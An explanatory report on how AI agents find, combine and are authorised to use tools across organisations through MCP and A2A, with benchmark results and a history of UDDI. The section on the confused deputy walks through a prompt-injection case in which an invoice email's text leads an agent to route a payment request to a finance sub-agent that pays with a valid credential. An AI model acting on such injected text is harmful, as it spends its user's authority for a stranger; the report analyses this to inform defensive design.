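# How AI agents find and combine tools across organisations, and how their access is authorised

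## Agents, tools and whose permission is being used

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can plan a step, call a tool, read the result and plan again. A tool is any function outside the model that the agent can call to read, compute, send or change something. A model without tools can only suggest steps. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the user then opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email by hand, while the model guesses at information it cannot access.

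A developer can give an agent a fixed set of tools. Increasingly, though, agents pick tools while they work, from catalogues that many organisations fill, and chain them into one workflow. The supply is large. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public code repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. (That is a count of published tools. It gives no idea how many of them anyone uses.)

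When several organisations own the tools, a single action can involve a person who asks for something, a model that determines how to do it, a program that holds the passwords and a service that receives the request. These may belong to four different parties, and it is often unclear whose permission the action uses.

### One tool call from start to finish

A weather lookup is about the simplest call there is. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools, gives the messages in full. The call goes like this:

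1. The host, which is the software that runs the agent and holds its credentials, asks a server what tools it offers. The server returns a tool definition for each one. For the weather tool this contains a name (`get_weather`), a description in plain English, and an input format with one required field, `location`.
2. The host puts the definitions into the model's context, meaning the text that the model reads before it produces any output. The user's request is in there too.
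3. The model outputs a structured call: the name `get_weather` and the argument "New York". Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
4. The host sends the call to the server. The server runs the function and returns a line of text (72°F, partly cloudy) with a flag that marks whether the call failed.
5. The host adds the result to the context. The model reads it and either answers the user or proposes another call.

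If the call fails, the error message usually goes back to the model as well. A booking tool might return the message that the departure date must be in the future, and the model can then correct the date and try again.

The model only produces text and the host carries out the calls, so the natural place to check a call is between steps 3 and 4, before the request leaves the host. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call at that point, but hosts can comply with the protocol without allowing this. Outside text reaches the model twice, as definitions in step 2 and as results in step 5. Whoever runs the server supplies the definitions, but a result can also contain text by third parties, as when a mail tool returns a stranger's message.

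Many different kinds of software can be tools in this sense. Surapani and colleagues list web APIs (interfaces through which one program makes requests of another), database queries, file operations, command-line programs, automated browsers and company workflow systems. A tool can also pass requests to another agent. In every case, the model receives a name, a description and an input format. One example in the specification is `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a database query. Its definition looks much like the weather tool's, but it runs whatever query the model writes.

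### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open protocol by which a host lists and calls the tools that a server offers. A developer who supports it no longer needs a custom connection for every tool. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the MCP development kits at over 400 million a month, though this is the company's own figure and measures developers' interest better than working connections. The host opens a separate connecting component, called a client, for each server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the context it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that a server asked to delete a file typically cannot read the conversation that led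 to the request. The July 2026 version also removed the opening handshake and the session identifier, so each request is now self-contained and includes the name of the client software (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one agent find another and give it a task. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026 (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). An agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. The receiving agent may reply at once or open a task, which passes through named states such as "working", "input required" or "completed" and produces a result called an artifact. The calling agent can see the card and the task's progress, but not the model, memory or tools the other agent uses. The A2A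 Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends using MCP to connect to tools and A2A to communicate with other agents. An agent that accepts a task over A2A will often call MCP tools to finish it, and the first agent cannot see those calls.

### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party has permission for the requested operation. The A2A library for the Go programming language, documented on pkg.go.dev, defines one error for callers without valid credentials and another for callers who lack permission.

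An agent can easily have valid permission to use a tool and still use it in a way the user did not authorise. For example, an agent may hold an access token, a credential that lets its bearer make certain requests for a limited time, whose scope (the set of operations it permits) is "send email". The mail service can confirm that the token is genuine and covers sending, but the token does not show whether the user wanted this message to go to this recipient. Similarly, a shop's server may give the agent a basket number to quote in later calls. The Model Context Protocol specification advises the server to check the caller's authority over the basket every time, because knowing the number does not prove a right to use it.

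To work out whose authority a call uses, one needs a list of the candidates. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority a request uses or whose rules limit it. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five layers:

- Layer 0 is the human user, or the person whose data the task concerns. Legitimate authority starts here, and every later action should trace back to something this person delegated.
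- Layer 1 is the operator, the organisation that sets the agent up, chooses its tools and issues its credentials. An operator can forbid things that a user asks for.
- Layer 2 is the main agent, which breaks the task into steps and selects tools.
- Layer 3 consists of sub-agents to which the main agent hands parts of the work. They may have their own memory and credentials.
- Layer 4 is the tool endpoint: the database, mailbox or payment service where the action takes place.

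The layers rank authority rather than map the route that messages take through a network, and Surapani and colleagues concede that real delegation branches and merges. Nobody has tested the scheme itself. It is a way of sorting the literature, from which they derive seven requirements for authorising agents. Its most useful feature is that it gives Layer 4 two roles. An agent needs permission to read a mailbox, but the mailbox also contains text written by strangers. Two records therefore matter for each call, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the information came from. A check that uses only the first will approve a payment even if the agent is making it because of instructions in an email.

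### The confused deputy

Programs misused valid authority in this way long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in SYSX, so staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler's licence covered that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

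The compiler had the right to change that file, although the user did not, and it had no way to specify which of its rights it was using. It ran with what Hardy calls "authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the licence that came with it. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces it to use.

Simple fixes do not work well. If the compiler refused to write debugging output into SYSX, it would also block users with a good reason to put a file there. If it refused only the name of the billing file, the other sensitive files in the directory would stay exposed. Tymshare added a command that let a program declare which of two authorities it was using, but then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write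 to it. A user asks for output by giving the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user with no rights over the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it.

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that the model treats as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues classify it as a variant of the confused deputy. In one case they describe, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit, and the sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service can verify the caller but has no way to detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

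The comparison holds, but an agent is easier to misuse than the compiler was. Tymshare's user had to run the compiler, whereas someone can attack an agent by email without having access to it. The compiler also never treated a file name as a command, but a model processes the user's request, the tool definitions and the email as one body of text, with no firm line between instructions to follow and content to read. Developers can train models to rank the user's instructions above third-party text. Surapani and colleagues consider this a useful first filter because it makes models obey injected text less often, but it doesn't limit the damage when they do. That damage depends much more on how much authority the agent holds at that moment than on how cleverly the injected text is worded.

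### Boundaries, and who sets the rules on each side

A workflow that combines tools can cross several kinds of line at once, and they often fall in different places.

An organisational boundary separates what one organisation runs from what another runs. An insurer's claims agent crosses one when it asks a repair shop's agent for a quote. A data boundary limits where information may go. A support agent with permission to read customer records crosses one if it pastes a record into an email about an unrelated task, even if the email stays inside the company. A trust boundary exists where one side cannot assume that the other's data, software or rules are sound. There can be one within a firm's own systems. A firm can vouch for the software of its own mail tool, but anyone can write the messages the tool returns, so the trust boundary lies between the tool and its output.

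The controls available at an organisational boundary depend on whether the parties share any rules. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change any part of the system on its own, as in an internal claims-processing pipeline. Under federated governance, several organisations place their agents in a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept an agreed set of rules. Each still governs its own agents but has no direct control over the others'. In open environments, agents interact over public infrastructure with no central authority, the starting assumption is distrust, and any common rules are adopted voluntarily.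 Each successive tier adds failures that a single organisation's controls cannot address.

A system can change tier without its owner changing anything. Reid and colleagues warn that if a customer or supplier starts using an agent to deal with a service built for humans, the system then contains an agent that its owner does not govern. They also report, from consultations with industry in mid-2026, that organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design. Much of what they describe for the upper two tiers therefore prepares for deployments that are still uncommon.

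### A purchase that involves three organisations

Take a manufacturer that needs 200 filters. An employee gives the job to the firm's purchasing agent, with a spending limit of €5,000. The filters cost €22 each, or €4,400 in all, and freight costs €280. The total of €4,680 leaves €320 to spare. The agent works with these parts:

| Part | Who runs it | What the purchase needs from it |
|---|---|---|
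| Mail tool | Manufacturer | Correspondence with the supplier and the broker |
| Contract tool | Manufacturer | The terms that apply to the order |
| Payment tool | Manufacturer | Payment for the filters and the freight |
| Catalogue tool | Filter supplier | The product and its price |
| Freight agent | Freight broker | A booking for the delivery |

The host reaches the catalogue over MCP and the freight agent over A2A. The employee is the Layer 0 principal, the manufacturer is the operator, the purchasing agent is the main agent, and the four tools are endpoints.

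The freight agent is harder to place in these layers. It takes work from the purchasing agent, as a sub-agent would, but the broker configured it and decides which tools it may call. Its presence also means the purchase is no longer under singular governance. The purchase is federated if the manufacturer and the broker have agreed on common rules for their agents, and open otherwise.

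## How agents combine tools, and what a shared interface saves

Composition means using several tools in one workflow, so that the output of one shapes the call to another. In the filter purchase, the agent needs the supplier's price before it can check that price against the contract, and the freight cost before it can check the total against the spending limit. Developers can organise such a workflow in several ways, which differ mainly in who decides the order of the calls and when they decide it.

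### Ways of combining tools

The most predictable option is a fixed workflow. A developer sets the order of steps in advance: look up the price, check the contract, book the freight, pay. A model may do part of a step, such as finding the delivery address in an email, but it does not choose the next step. Reid and colleagues would not count such a system as an agent, because it has no loop. The firm can test the whole workflow before anyone relies on it and give each step only the access it needs. However, a fixed workflow copes poorly with events the developer did not plan for, such as the supplier discontinuing the filter.

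Some firms that use agents to serve customers stay close to this design. A router sends the customer's query and the entire original context to a specialist agent, and often only one agent is active at a time. Reid and colleagues note that this leaves little room for miscommunication but makes the agents less flexible at solving problems.

Alternatively, the model can choose the next call after each result, as in the loop in the weather example. If the filter is out of stock, the model can look for an equivalent or write to the supplier. This suits tasks whose steps aren't known until some results are in. However, every result passes through the model, which takes time, costs money and adds a chance of misreading something. Two runs of the same request can also follow different steps, so one successful test is weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

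A model can also write a short program that makes many calls, which the host then runs in an isolated environment. Suppose the manufacturer wants to compare prices for 300 parts. In the loop, the model would have to propose 300 calls and read 300 results. With a program, it writes the instructions once and reads only the final comparison. However, a person who approves the program may not be able to tell which calls it will make, because later calls can depend on the results of earlier ones. The host therefore has to check each call as the program makes it. A bug in the program can also repeat the same mistake 300 times before anyone notices.

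Finally, an agent can hand a task to another agent. Coding products already do this within one firm, where a main agent starts several workers on sub-tasks in parallel. Handing a task to another firm's agent is useful because that firm has knowledge and systems the caller lacks. The manufacturer's purchasing agent can ask the freight broker's agent for delivery by a certain day without knowing anything about the broker's carriers. However, the manufacturer cannot see or test the steps, and the freight agent can act only on what the request contains. For example, the lorry may arrive at three if the request doesn't mention that the loading dock closes at noon.

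A developer can combine these approaches. For the filter purchase, it would make sense to let the model search the catalogue and correspond with the supplier, then have ordinary code check the contract, add up the total, compare it with €5,000 and pay, always in that order.

### 240 connectors or 46 adapters

Suppose a company runs 6 agent applications and wants each to reach the same 40 services. Without a shared protocol, developers must write a connector for every pair, or 6 × 40 = 240 connectors. With one, each application and each service needs a single adapter, or 6 + 40 = 46 adapters. The difference grows as the company adds applications or services. A 41st service, for example, would need six more connectors without the protocol but only one more adapter with it.

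Connecting each of *m* applications to each of *n* services takes *m* × *n* separate connectors, or *m* + *n* adapters with a shared interface. The saving depends on how many services the applications share. One application with 40 services needs 40 connectors or 41 adapters, so MCP saves work only if other people have already written most of the adapters. They often have, which is much of MCP's appeal. Six applications that use five services each need 30 connectors. With a shared interface, they need 11 adapters if they all use the same five services, but 36 if no two applications share a service.

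These figures cover only the work of passing messages. Someone still has to decide, for each of the 240 pairs of application and service, whether the application may use the service and for which operations. The number of combinations to test doesn't fall to 46 either, because two applications may run different models, which can interpret the same tool definition differently. When a service changes its tool, the change affects all six applications at once, and someone has to support them. The companies also need contracts that cover price, liability and the use of data, and they have to agree on what the fields in a message mean.

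Servers may omit even information that the protocol lets them provide. MCP lets a server label its tools with safety annotations, such as a warning that a tool can delete data, but these are optional. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) took a census of 24,135 registered servers, drew 400 at random and probed each one. Of the tools, 58.8% lacked the annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-curated set of servers, so studies that look only at well-known servers will underestimate how often annotations are missing.

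Surapani and colleagues write that composition reduces integration friction, but they do not measure the reduction. In its July 2026 announcement, the vendor Anthropic quotes customers who praise lower complexity and easier scaling, but none of them gives a figure for hours or costs. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) did measure a benefit, but only while the agent runs. It tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that adding MCP tools made most of the models more accurate and let them finish in fewer steps. None of these sources shows how much work a shared interface saves in building connections, so the figures 240 and 46 are best read as a count of components. A company that wants to know its own saving could record the hours it spends on its first and tenth connections, including permissions and testing.

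### The public registry that closed

Companies have tried a shared format with a public list of services before. UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration), announced in September 2000, was a standard for registries of web services, which are functions that other companies' software can call over the internet. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran a public registry based on it. In *UDDI R.I.P*, Tilkov (2010) recalled the vision that a small producer of a local speciality would appear on a large retailer's website just by publishing its services in this global directory.

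IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed the UDDI Business Registry in January 2006. Their official reason, given in *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, was that the main goal had been to prove that the standard worked, and five years of operation with over 50,000 replicated entries had done so. Tilkov called this spin and said the registry had only ever held test entries and leftovers from people who had tried it and moved on.

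Measurements from the time suggest that he exaggerated, but not wildly. For *A Survey of Public Web Services*, Kim and Rosu collected data from the registry every week from August 2003 to January 2004. They found about 1,200 registered services, far fewer than the 50,000 entries, which probably included other kinds of records, such as company listings. About 67% of the registrations did not lead to a retrievable service description, and roughly 16% of the remainder were down. That leaves around 330 working services, or 28% of those listed. Over the six months, registrations rose slowly while valid ones fell slightly.

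Microsoft's *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), a post on the company's developer blog, gives a more convincing reason than the official one. Anyone could publish, nobody checked quality or removed dead entries, and there was no direct funding for either task. The post includes a guess that later public registries would charge a fee and guarantee the quality of their listings. Web services themselves remained in use. Al-Masri and Mahmoud reported in *Investigating Web Services on the World Wide Web* (2008) that search engines had become a major way to find them. They collected 5,077 distinct references to service descriptions from search engines and the remaining registries, and judged 63% of the available services to be active.

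A programmer who found a service through UDDI generally still had to write software to use it, whereas a model can read an MCP tool definition and propose a call within seconds. This saves much of the effort that made UDDI unattractive, but somebody still has to remove dead and misleading entries, and an agent may act on a bad entry before any person has seen it. MCP also does not make suppliers interchangeable. Steve Loughran commented on Tilkov's post that companies had turned out to be unable to switch service providers dynamically.

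### How far this has gone

The count of 177,436 published tools comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and that at least one user had starred, then added servers from the Smithery registry and two popular lists. This gave 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, used a language model to check that each entry was a real server, and kept only servers with clearly defined tools, which left 19,388.

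The model then sorted the tools into three groups: perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the agent. Human reviewers agreed with its labels 81% of the time. Stein also obtained monthly download counts for 3,854 of the servers. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though they make up only 36% of published tools. General-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer drove most of the increase. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Software development still accounts for about 90% of server downloads.

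The 65% figure is only a rough measure of use, because it is based on downloads, which record installations rather than calls. Stein's method also treats each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a developer installs a file server and only reads files with it, the server's writing tools still add to the action share. The counts leave out servers that run remotely and connectors built into chatbots. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what they use routinely.

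Anthropic reports 400 million monthly downloads of the kits that programmers use to build servers and hosts, a fourfold increase during 2026. Stein's series instead counts downloads of the servers themselves, which were about 14 million in February 2026. Anthropic also lists over 950 servers in its own directory and claims that millions of people use them every day.

Despite this growth, by mid-2026 Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions through an explicit protocol. Their sample was small; they thank ten people by name, from firms such as online marketplaces, insurers and startups. They did find agents that affect one another by accident, through shared documents, calendars or code.

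These findings are compatible because they measure different things. A programmer who installs a browser tool for a coding assistant adds to Stein's download count and may add to Anthropic's, but connects no agents to each other. Much of the measured growth comes from people like this programmer. Even companies that use agents tend to supervise them closely. Stein cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% typically allowed an agent no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

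### Small error rates over many calls

Long workflows often fail even when nobody attacks them. Suppose a workflow makes eight tool calls and each succeeds 98% of the time. If failures are independent, all eight calls succeed in about 85% of runs (0.98⁸), so about one run in seven contains a failure. With 20 calls, all succeed in only 67% of runs.

Retries help a great deal where they are possible. If the host notices each failure and retries once, and the second attempt is also independent, a call fails for good only 0.04% of the time and more than 99% of eight-call runs succeed. But the host has to know that the call failed, which is hard when a search for the wrong part number returns a normal result. Repeating the call also has to be safe. If a payment seems to have failed but actually went through, a retry could pay twice.

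Real failures are rarely independent, since one outage can spoil several calls at once. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) accounts for this by measuring, for command-line tasks, what share of the runs that reach each segment also pass it. Multiplying these shares gives the exact share of runs that pass every segment, whether or not the failures are related. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.88 per segment and GLM-5.3-Flash 0.74, but over six segments, 47% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's runs passed them all, nearly three times GLM-5.3-Flash's 16%.

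*ChainWorld* (2026) found a similar pattern by joining single desktop tasks into chains. None of the four models it tested completed more than 31% of the chains, though they succeeded more often on individual tasks. The models often made real progress in the chains they failed, but that progress is of little use if the last task was the one that mattered.

### Results on multi-tool tasks over MCP

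Two large benchmarks from 2026 test agents on MCP servers. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks using 36 real servers, and 98.6% of the tasks needed at least two servers. The prompts named no tools. Each task gave the model between 6 and 37 tools, of which it needed between 2 and 8. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of the tasks, and the weakest passed 40.2%.

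To pass, an answer had to earn 75% of the credit available for a list of expected facts, so an answer with three of four facts right would pass. That standard is reasonable for a research question, but under it the filter purchase could pass with the wrong quantity.

Bandi and colleagues also sorted roughly 6,900 failures by cause. In 36.7% of them, the problem was the tool call itself, such as a malformed input, the wrong tool or no call at all. In the other 63.3%, the model misunderstood the task, stopped too early or drew the wrong conclusion from what the tools returned. A shared interface standardises the call, so it can do little about most of these failures. The mix of causes shifts with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped too early in 36.3% of its failures and Opus 4.7 in 3.8%, but Opus 4.7 combined its results wrongly in 25% of its failures.

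*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test, running 24 models on 750 tasks over 121 servers. It ignored the final answer and checked whether the agent made the calls and obtained the values that any correct solution needs. To solve a task, an agent had to pass this check in all three attempts. The best model solved 51% of the tasks, and 31% were solved by no model. The strongest models' success rates on a single attempt were 7 to 8 percentage points higher, so testing an agent only once overstates how dependable it is.

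Success also fell as tasks needed longer chains of tools:

| Tools in the chain | Tasks solved, average of 24 models |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 39% |
| 3–4 | 23% |
| 5 or more | 13% |

Longer tasks may be harder in other ways, so compounding may not explain the whole fall. The average was about 14% in the hardest categories, which required the agent to choose among servers and combine several steps. In all these tests, the agent already had access to the tools it needed. When it had to find them in a catalogue of 1,168 tools, scores fell by a further 16 to 23 points.

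The benchmark's absolute scores are probably somewhat too low. It replays recorded results, so an agent that takes a route that isn't in the recording receives an error. When people reviewed one model's results, they confirmed about 95% of the passes but agreed with the automatic grader on only 74% of all cases, so the grader failed a fair number of runs they thought were correct. Kamiński and colleagues also found 104 tasks whose reference solution was faulty, and leaving these out raised every model's score by about six points. The ranking of the models stayed the same.

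The 82.2% and 51% figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and scoring differ. Newer models have also come out since both tests. For someone planning a workflow, the fall in scores as chains get longer matters more than either figure.

### One record, two meanings

A workflow can also go wrong even when every call succeeds. Suppose a café chain's agent sends a coffee importer an order with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 07/03. The chain means 18 bags on 7 March. The importer sells by the crate and puts the month first, so its system reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July. If a crate holds 12 bags, the chain will receive 216 bags instead of 18, and they will arrive 118 days late.

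The message is valid, since an input format may require just a whole number and a piece of text, and this order contains both. The importer's server returns a success message and neither firm's logs show an error, so retrying would not help. A model might detect the ambiguity and request clarification, but it might equally fill in whichever unit seems likely.

A separate field for the unit and a date format that starts with the year would prevent this mix-up. The firms would still have to agree how many bags make a crate, and whether the date refers to dispatch or arrival. MCP only gives them a place to record what they agree, in the tool definition. UDDI had a related problem. Tilkov complained that companies had to customise it to do anything useful with it, and that the customised versions no longer worked together.

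### Half-finished workflows

Within a single database, a program can group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Nobody can do this for the filter purchase, because the manufacturer, the supplier and the broker each keep their own records, and none can reverse an entry in another's.

Suppose the agent books the freight for €280 and then learns that the supplier has only 150 filters. The agent can only ask the broker to cancel the booking. That is a new request, which needs its own permission, may incur a fee and can fail. If the manufacturer's systems crash before the agent sends that request, the broker will still have a lorry on its way to collect goods that nobody has ordered.

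If the payment tool does not reply, the €4,400 may or may not have gone out, so trying again could pay it twice and giving up could leave it unpaid. The usual remedy is to attach a unique identifier to the payment, so that the service can recognise a repeat and return the original result. This works only if the service supports such identifiers and the host sends the same one both times.

The agent can reduce the damage by taking the steps in a careful order. It can first ask the supplier and the broker for reservations that lapse after a few hours, then check the stock, the contract and the total, and only then confirm. But it still has to confirm one reservation before the other. If the process fails between the two confirmations, the manufacturer will have the filters or the lorry, but not both, and a person will have to resolve the problem by phone.

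## Finding a tool

Before the purchasing agent can book a delivery, it has to find a provider. A server that the host already uses may list a suitable tool. If the catalogue is too large to read, a search tool can return a few definitions from it. The agent can also use a registry or an agent card to find a provider that the manufacturer has never dealt with.

### Listing the tools of a connected server

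Asking a server for its tool definitions before every step would be slow, so hosts keep a copy. Previously, a host learned of changes by asking again or through notifications, which needed a connection that stayed open. McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, proposed two extra fields, which the July 2026 version of MCP adopted:

- `ttlMs` gives the number of milliseconds for which the host may treat the list as fresh. A value of 300,000 means five minutes.
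- `cacheScope` tells a shared cache whether it may give the list to any user ("public") or only to the user who asked ("private").

With a five-minute time limit, a host that needs the tool list after two minutes uses its saved copy, and one that needs it after six requests it again. A change notification ends the limit early. If the server is down, the host may keep using the old list. Long lists arrive in pages, each with its own time limit, so a tool can appear twice or go missing if the list changes between fetches of two pages.

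The scope field matters most at a gateway, a shared program between many users and many servers. If a server tailors its list to each user but marks it public, the gateway may show one user's tools to another. McCaffrey made the field compulsory because it has no safe default, yet a comment in the same proposal gives "public" as the default. If a server omits the field, a gateway should assume "private". Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* gives more cautious defaults for the Python development kit, a cache lifetime of zero milliseconds and a scope of "private", and lets clients ignore the hints.

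The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog also recommends that servers return tools in a fixed order. Model providers can reuse earlier processing of a prompt only where the opening text is identical, so reordering the list costs money even if no tool has changed.

### Why listing everything fails

Tool definitions take up space in the model's context. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at Alibaba Cloud, where the definitions of 120 networking tools took up more than 166,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for two Qwen models. By the paper's measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 could fit the definitions of 125 of the company's tools in its context, and Gemini 3 Flash, which has a context of a million tokens, could fit 774.

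Whether a company can list all its tools for a model depends largely on how long their definitions are. One catalogue of 456 functions, used in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026), took up about 65,000 tokens, or 142 per function, compared with nearly 1,400 per tool for Alibaba's networking tools. A company with a few hundred short definitions can still list them all, though it pays for those tokens in every model call.

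Models also choose tools less accurately from long lists. On ToolBench, a public benchmark, Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640. *HumanMCP* (2026) found that accuracy in three older, smaller models fell from about 98% with 10 tools to about 88% with 100. A longer list is more likely to contain the right tool, but this doesn't help much. In *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), a list of 100 almost always contained the right tool, but the models' accuracy was 10 to 16 percentage points lower than with a list of 10, and the longer list used ten times as many tokens. Newer models probably handle long lists better, but they still have to process the extra tokens.

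### How hybrid search works

A search tool keeps the full catalogue out of the model's context. The model sends a short query and receives a few tool definitions. Most systems build this search from two methods.

Word matching scores each tool by the words it shares with the query. The usual formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones and each repetition of a word less weight than the last. Word matching is good at finding exact names such as `create_pull_request`, but a query for a "lorry" will miss a tool whose description mentions only "road haulage".

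Embedding search can match a query to a tool description that uses different words. A model converts each description into a long list of numbers (an embedding), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search converts the query in the same way and returns the tools whose numbers are closest to the query's. Embedding search often misses exact product codes and parameter names, which word matching catches.

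Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the results. The two kinds of score are on different scales, so a common technique, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each tool's position in each list:

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{\text{lists}} \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}(t)}$$

A freight tool that comes first in word matching and twelfth in embedding search scores 1/61 + 1/72 = 0.0303. A tool that comes third and second scores 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320, so it ranks higher. A tool that comes first in embedding search but is missing from the word-matching list scores only 0.0164. If each list has 15 entries, a tool that comes last on both still scores 0.0267. Every tool on both lists therefore ranks above every tool on only one, which puts a haulier at a disadvantage if its description lacks the words customers use.

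Li and colleagues tested the methods on 3,616 Alibaba tools. The right tool was among the first 15 results for 98.2% of queries with hybrid search, 83.1% with embeddings alone and 67.7% with word matching alone. Alibaba's tool names are full of product identifiers, which favours a method that includes word matching. On ToolBench, where descriptions are more generic, hybrid search had a smaller lead over embeddings, at 97.5% to 95.5%.

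Given the 15 hybrid search results from Alibaba's catalogue, the model picked the right tool in 81.6% of cases, so most of the remaining errors came after the search. Compared with listing 372 tools, the shorter list cut the average selection time from 55.7 to 6.2 seconds and token use from about 506,000 to 21,000.

### SCOUT: 2,000 tools behind two

*Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes SCOUT, a PayPal system that uses this kind of search. Its catalogue has over 2,000 tools, but an agent that asks for the list receives only two, `tool_search` and `execute_tool`. The agent describes its task to `tool_search`, which takes 15 candidates from each search method, merges them and returns the best five by default. The agent then passes the exact name of its chosen tool to `execute_tool`, and the gateway forwards the call to the right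 server. Both steps are ordinary MCP calls, so existing hosts need no changes.

Saha and colleagues report that tool definitions at the start of a conversation fell from 140,200 tokens to 1,300. Each search then adds about 2,500, so a conversation with three searches uses around 8,800, which is still a large saving. The starting figure is puzzling, though. Each search returns five tools, which works out to 500 tokens per tool. At that length, 2,000 tools would need a million tokens, and 140,200 tokens would cover only about 280 tools. Either searches tend to return tools with unusually long definitions, or the earlier conversations did not load the whole catalogue.

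The accuracy test used 49 queries, four of which had no matching tool in the catalogue. The right tool was among the first five results for 95.6% of the rest. It reportedly came first for 84.8%, but this can't be right, because it came first for 84.6% of 13 queries in one part of the test and 75.6% of 33 in the other, which is about 78% overall.

Some misses involved closely related tools. For a request to schedule a meeting, the search ranked the tool for answering invitations above the one for creating events. Search was also slower than planned, with the slowest 5% of searches taking at least 936 milliseconds against a target of 500. PayPal measured search quality, token use and delay, but not whether agents completed more tasks.

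### Requests that need several tools

Most of PayPal's test queries needed one tool, but the filter purchase needs several. If a task needs six tools and a separate search finds each one 95.6% of the time, the agent will find all six only 76% of the time, assuming the searches fail independently.

Zhang, who has no stake in any of the products, measured how often a search's first 16 results include every tool a request needs. One test set, AppWorld, simulates everyday apps and had 345 requests that typically needed six functions. The other, MCP-Bench, had 103 tasks over 257 tools from real MCP servers.

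| Search method | Complete, AppWorld | Complete, MCP-Bench | Model calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0% | 13% | 0 |
| Embeddings (better of two) | 6% | 33% | 0 |
| Model splits the request, then embeddings | 4% | 36% | 1 |
| Match the server first, then the tool | 0% | 24% | 1 |
| Graph of which tools feed others | 10% | 24% | 0 |
| Model browses a hierarchy of tools | 30% | 40% | 31–38 |
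| Search model trained on the same catalogue | 33% | 58% | 0 |

The two best methods were browsing the hierarchy, which took about five minutes per request, and the trained search model, which needed 75 to 90 example requests with the correct tools marked. A company would have to supply these examples for its own catalogue.

Zhang then gave an agent the trained model's 16 results for each of 60 AppWorld tasks. The agent completed all 21 tasks for which the results included every tool needed, but only 2 of the other 39. When Zhang supplied the correct tools for those 39, the agent completed 26, so missing tools explain most of the failures. The browsing method usually found the function named in the request but missed those that produce its inputs. In the filter purchase, it might find the tool that books a lorry but miss the one that looks up the depot code required for the booking.

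These figures may be too pessimistic for a system like SCOUT. Zhang did not test a hybrid of word matching and embeddings, and gave the agent one fixed set of tools. An agent with a search tool can search again when it gets stuck. But *LiveMCPBench* (2025) found that retrieval was the main bottleneck for 12 models, and scores in DynamicMCPBench also fell when agents had to search a catalogue. One remedy is to record which tools depend on others and return them together. Li and colleagues report that their gateway always returned complete chains of tools this way, though this is the developers' own result.

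### Finding a provider through a registry or an agent card

Sometimes no connected server has the tool an agent needs. The official MCP Registry, launched as a preview in September 2025, is an open catalogue of publicly available servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). To publish there, a provider must prove that it controls the name it uses. According to the Model Context Protocol publishing guide, a provider that logs in with GitHub can use names that start with `io.github.` and the account name, and one that proves control of a web domain can use names based on that domain. For some kinds of software package, the registry also checks that the provider owns the package.

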